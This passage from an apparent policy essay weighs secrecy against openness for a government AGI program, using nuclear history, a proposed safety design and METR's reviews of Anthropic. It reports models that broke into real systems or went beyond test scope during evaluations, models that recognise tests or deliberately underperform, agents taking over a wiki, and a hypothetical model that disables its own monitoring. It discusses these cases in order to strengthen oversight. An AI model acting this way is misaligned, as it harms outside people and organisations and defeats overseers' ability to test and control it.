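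Other supporters of a national program would rather copy Apollo than the Manhattan Project. Such a program would have a declared goal, a published budget and an open record of its failures, and it could recruit people who would not or could not get a security clearance. Congress could also compare its promises with its results. Apollo was not completely open, since NASA kept the Phillips review from Congress. Theft was also a smaller risk for Apollo than it would be for an AGI program, because building a Moon rocket from stolen plans would still have taken factories and years of work, while running a model from stolen weights would take only enough computers.

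### Whether there should be one project

Aschenbrenner and the Harrises both assume that a single American project might be worth having. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson question this in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024), which compares a single project with several competing ones on three points.

They find it unclear how a single project would affect racing. Merging the American companies would end the race between them, which might leave more time for safety, but China could see a government project as a threat and speed up. The effect on security is also unclear. A single project would have fewer buildings and people to protect, and the government could pay for better defenses, but it would be a more tempting target and might provoke a serious attempt at theft sooner. The effect on power is clearer, because a single project would have no domestic rival and whoever controlled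 it could gain far more influence than the head of any one company has. They tentatively conclude that centralizing the work would be a mistake, but admit great uncertainty.

Competition can also help catch errors. Early in the Second World War, American scientists considered only a uranium bomb that relied on slow neutrons, until British scientists in a separate program told them it would fizzle. Competing AI companies can likewise find faults in one another's models, at least while they publish something about them. But companies in a close race may skip tests they would run if they had no competitors.

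In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang object on military grounds, arguing that China would not wait while the United States built a system that could dominate it, and might sabotage the project with a cyberattack or worse. Secrecy could add to this danger, because a rival that can see a huge data center but doesn't know its purpose may assume the worst. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues more broadly that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The Manhattan Project is a poor guide to the risk of sabotage, because Germany had no practical way to bomb Oak Ridge, while an AGI project's data centers would be visible from space.

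## Which lessons carry over to a government AGI program

### Whether the nuclear comparison misleads

A president who orders a nuclear launch kills people directly, whereas the head of an AI company releases a model that other people may later use to cause harm. Gibbons uses this contrast to argue that nuclear weapons have no counterpart to the release of a powerful general tool, though the comparison still helps as a warning against giving one person so much responsibility. None of the programs compared here handed its product to millions of users, so they offer little guidance on when to release a model. They offer more on the earlier stage, when an employee finds a fault and a manager has to decide what to do about it. That problem took much the same form in shuttle programs, submarine programs and anthrax laboratories, and an AI program would probably face it too.

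Other critics object that AI, unlike a bomb, is a general-purpose technology, that software is hard to detect, that private companies lead the work, and that experts disagree about the risks. Hatz (2025) collected these objections in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz answers that the comparison can be useful without a close match, because learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also a lesson. That is fair, but the review included only works that engaged with nuclear history and made recommendations for AI. That sample leans toward researchers who already find the comparison useful, so it can't be used to estimate how often the comparison misleads.

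Several of the works Hatz reviewed are skeptical of secrecy. Ord, for example, argues that even if security were as tight as it was at Los Alamos, key ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind, leaving little time for safety work at the end. If so, Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan to use a lead for safety work is riskier than it looks.

### How AI differs from the earlier hazards

Telling other operators about accidents matters even more for AI than it did for reactors or submarines, because many copies of one model can run at once with the same flaws. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests built by the same partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. Anyone else using similar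 tests needed to know, and a warning would have revealed nothing about how to build the model.

In most of the historical cases, insiders knew about the flaw first, often because they could test for it. Staff at the first RBMK measured how steam affected the chain reaction, and Sandia's engineers burned circuit boards. There is no agreed test of whether an AI system is safe. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes that American reactor designs must keep the expected frequency of large core meltdowns below one in 10,000 years. Existing frameworks for AI set no comparable limit, and nobody could yet show that a very advanced model met one. Insiders at an AI program are therefore less likely to know when they are wrong. Anthropic took eleven months to notice a gap in one of the classifiers it uses to screen for dangerous use, according to the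 blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The lack of an agreed test weakens the case for secrecy, because a small staff with security clearances can easily share a mistaken assumption.

Unlike a bomb, an AI model may recognize that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use, or deliberately do badly on tests for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. This strengthens the case for keeping test questions secret, since a future model could learn them from published text. But a government program would have less reason to hide a discovery that models recognize a certain kind of test, because other developers probably rely on similar ones.

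The historical errors took a median of roughly a decade to correct, while AI companies release new models every few months. Even the year and a half that Babcock & Wilcox and its regulator lost before Three Mile Island would span several generations of models. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that if AI made research thirty times faster, supervisors might need at least thirty times as many hours of review to keep up. This speed makes it more important to give safety staff the power to refuse, because a refusal takes effect at once and persuasion can take years. It also weakens the case for withholding accident reports, since a report that comes out decades later, as Windscale's did, would be useless. A lead of a few months is easy to lose, which is a reason to protect methods but not to withhold accident reports. Faulty AI models can, however, be corrected faster than old bombs, because an operator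 can withdraw a model within hours from every computer the operator controls, whereas crews had to refit the bombs one at a time.

During the Second World War, the Army could gather much of the relevant expertise at Los Alamos. Most AI specialists now work for companies, universities and nonprofits, and foreign citizens generally cannot get an American security clearance. A classified program would therefore exclude many of the people able to check it, which is another reason for openness. Publicity might also work better for AI than it did for reactors. Henry Kendall and Daniel Ford had to get the government's own experts to disclose their doubts about emergency cooling, while many outside AI researchers could judge a safety argument themselves if they were allowed to read it.

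The best argument for secrecy is still that a spy could copy a model's weights at once, and nobody could take them back. The US Navy's record suggests that an organization can guard its designs and still correct them, as long as people inside can talk freely. But the Navy could calculate how its reactors would behave. An AGI program is less able to predict how its models will behave, so it has less reason to trust its own judgment. Outside review also adds a security risk, because attackers can target the reviewers. Attackers stole a key to public models from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, in March 2026 and probed its systems in May. They tried to reach internal data but failed, and METR (2026) counted both incidents as near misses.

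Most of the historical programs corrected errors only after a serious accident. An AGI program might not be able to recover from such an accident, because losing control of a system more capable than people could be irreversible. The program would have to learn from near misses, which earlier programs often did not record.

### A design for a central project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should run a single AGI project, and asks only how to make one safer. Three of the design's seven features concern rival countries, ways to verify treaties, and the use of AI to do AI research. The other four govern warnings and decisions inside the project.

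Technical teams would have to report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, and also whenever effective training compute grew by a set factor or a model showed an ability on a fixed list. When Hastings-Woodhouse wrote, OpenAI's rules called for new tests at every doubling of effective compute, and Anthropic's at every fourfold increase.

For emergency reports, the design borrows from CRITIC, a system created in 1959 to carry urgent intelligence to the president. CRITIC cut the delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year. It is a good model for news that everyone agrees is urgent. But the SRAM-A missile stayed on alert because officials did not act on a warning they had, not because the warning reached them slowly. The design would send these reports mainly upward, whereas the Navy's reactor headquarters also sent incident reports to other parts of its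 program.

An employee who disagreed with a decision could use a dissent channel that had to resolve the complaint, not merely record it. Hastings-Woodhouse's model is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a panel of three people, ideally experts from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews each case. In the AGI project, a surrogate could argue the case so that the employee stayed anonymous, and the employee could appeal. Joseph Kelly's memorandum before Three Mile Island, which never got a clear answer, shows why the channel should have to resolve complaints. The process fits an AGI program less well because a panel on reactors can often settle a dispute by calculation, but a panel on AI may have no way to tell who is right. Anonymity may also be harder to protect in a compartmentalized program, where so few people may know about a given test that the complaint itself identifies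 its author.

A civilian board of technical experts would have to approve each training run at a new scale and each listed use of the finished model inside the project. Hastings-Woodhouse contrasts this board with the Interim Committee of 1945, which advised the president on atomic energy. Four physicists advised the committee without being full members, and their recommendations were not binding. The AGI board's members would be chosen on the model of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, but an act of Congress would make its decisions binding.

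The nuclear board's recent history shows a problem with this plan. If a president left seats empty, a board that needed a supermajority could not approve anything, and officials would soon look for a way around it. Choosing experts would also be harder for AGI than for reactors. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk.

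Auditors, perhaps under a special inspector general, would check whether staff followed the safety rules and whether the rules worked. A separate team would do nothing but estimate the risk, so that people who wanted to proceed could not understate it. The space shuttle program supports this separation, because its managers estimated a far lower risk than its working engineers did. But the shuttle's flight record eventually showed whose estimates were closer, and no comparable record exists for AI catastrophes. Auditors can also miss fraud, as the Navy's did for decades with its steel castings.

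The boldest part is the pause rules, which would let any member of the technical staff stop a training run at once by telling a designated senior employee. That employee would stay away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The person who asked for the halt might have to justify it within an hour, and the board would have the final say on a long pause. Toyota's factory workers can similarly stop a production line, and even the lowest-ranked sailor on a carrier's flight deck can halt flight operations. These workers can usually see what is wrong, but an AI engineer may only suspect a problem.

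The project would also need a safety case and a supermajority vote of the board before it started training, moved to the next stage, used a model internally or gave a model new permissions. This puts the burden of proof on the project, as Sidney Drell's panel wanted for nuclear weapons. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that it may become possible to train a very advanced model before anyone can write a watertight safety case for it, so the rules would probably delay AGI.

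A government that thought it was in a race would be tempted to drop its pause rules. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a critic's complaint that Anthropic's newer safety policy abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A pause rule written into law would be harder to drop. The Navy's depth limits suggest that a rule may also last longer if it lets useful work continue, since submarines could still operate in shallower water while they waited for repairs. An AGI program could likewise restrict what a model may do while its safety is in doubt, instead of shutting it down.

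### What METR learned from private access

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the closest present equivalent to a cleared outsider's work. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. They read an internal version of the risk report, which contained examples missing from the public one. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of safeguards or training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

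After seeing examples withheld from the public report, Jurkovic and colleagues judged Anthropic's monitoring weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but removed nothing. Still, the reviewers worked only from the report they were given, so they depended on what the company had chosen to write down.

METR had much deeper access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from August 12 to October 29 Anthropic provided internal training measurements, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers where a redaction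 mattered.

Private access again revealed information that the public version left out. According to Brinsa, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while acknowledging in the private version that a factor above two was plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

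Outside review helped even before METR had read the evidence. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test records and found three break-ins. In August, while assembling records to share with METR, its staff found a batch that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in from January.

### One warning in three programs

Flaws in safety evidence can be ordinary mistakes. Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as negative in making this argument. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence was inadequate to establish it.

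As an example of a more serious flaw, suppose a classified AGI program tests whether a model will disable its own monitoring to finish a task. The model does so in 2 of 1,000 trials (0.2%), below the program's limit of 0.5%. An engineer reads the model's written reasoning and finds that in 900 trials it mentioned that it might be in a test. Both failures came in the other 100, a rate of 2%. If the model's suspicion made no difference, both failures would fall in that group only about 1% of the time. But with only two failures, the true rate when the model suspects nothing could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%, so the test cannot establish whether the model is safe or dangerous.

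Under full compartmentalization, the engineer can report the concern to a supervisor and almost no one else. Without access to the training data, the engineer cannot check whether the model learned to recognize this test. The supervisor has to deliver the model on time, and the official result is a pass. Each level of management shortens the account until senior officials read only "0.2%, below the limit", much as shuttle managers saw conclusions without the doubts behind them. A team using the same test on another model never learns of the problem, just as Leningrad's findings never reached the engineers at Chernobyl. A good supervisor might order a better test that afternoon without leaking any secrets. If the supervisor does nothing, the engineer has few lawful ways to raise the concern elsewhere, and the flaw may remain until the model does something serious enough to investigate.

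In a variation on this case, the program has a security-cleared outside board that can withhold approval and must publish its findings. The engineer's surrogate sends the board the analysis. The board's staff read the records and order 1,000 new trials that look more like ordinary work, and the model fails 12 of them, or 1.2%. The board refuses to let the program use the model more widely and publishes a short finding that the original test understated a dangerous behavior because the model often recognized that it was being tested. The finding leaves out the test questions and the details of the monitoring. Other developers can start checking their own tests the same day.

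This outcome depends on arrangements that have failed before. A board with only one member left could not vote. If the board could only advise, managers could hear its advice without acting on it, as officials did through years of briefings from Sandia. If the program controlled the redactions, it could redact the failure rate.

In a program with public reporting, the engineer's account would go into an open database anonymously, as pilots' reports do. Hundreds of researchers might read it within a week, and some might find a better test or a mistake in the statistics. But rivals would also learn what the model can do and where its monitoring is weak. Publication would not oblige anyone to act. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, had the report on Davis-Besse well before the accident at Three Mile Island. Open programs also do not always report promptly. According to *AI Agents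 Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026), OpenAI seems to have known for many months that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki before it disclosed this.

The board is the best of the three arrangements for this warning, because it requires someone with all the evidence to decide and still lets other developers learn of the flaw. Public reporting would be the next best, because it would at least spread the warning, which compartmentalization is designed to prevent.

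### What a program could publish

Most of what outsiders need in order to check a program is different from what a thief would want:

| Information | What the program could publish | What it might have to keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What its best internal models can do, in general terms | Instructions for dangerous tasks |
| Incidents and near misses | What happened, which safeguard failed and when staff noticed | Weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet |
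| Safety arguments | The claims, the main evidence and the known gaps | Test questions and details that would help someone defeat a safeguard |
| Dissent | The technical objection and the answer to it | The dissenter's name |
| Training methods | The goals that developers try to train into a model | Techniques that would let a rival catch up |
| Weights | Nothing | All of them |

Developers and governments already disclose some of their safety errors without giving away a model. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported an incident from its own testing in August 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, a Claude model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organizations. Anthropic's August risk report also covered several of the company's own mistakes. The mistakes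 Mowshowitz lists in *Anthropic Risk Report* include training directly on misaligned behavior and letting unmonitored agents run with access to sensitive resources.

The program should not be the only judge of what to redact from reports about it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A board for a government program could make the same kind of statement without revealing secrets.

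Some evidence is hard to divide this way. To show how much AI is speeding up its research, a developer may have to reveal the methods behind the speedup. Anthropic gave this reason for redacting so much of METR's November assessment. A government program would face the same difficulty, with military rivals as well as commercial ones. The board would then have to read everything itself and tell the public whether the withheld evidence changed its conclusions.
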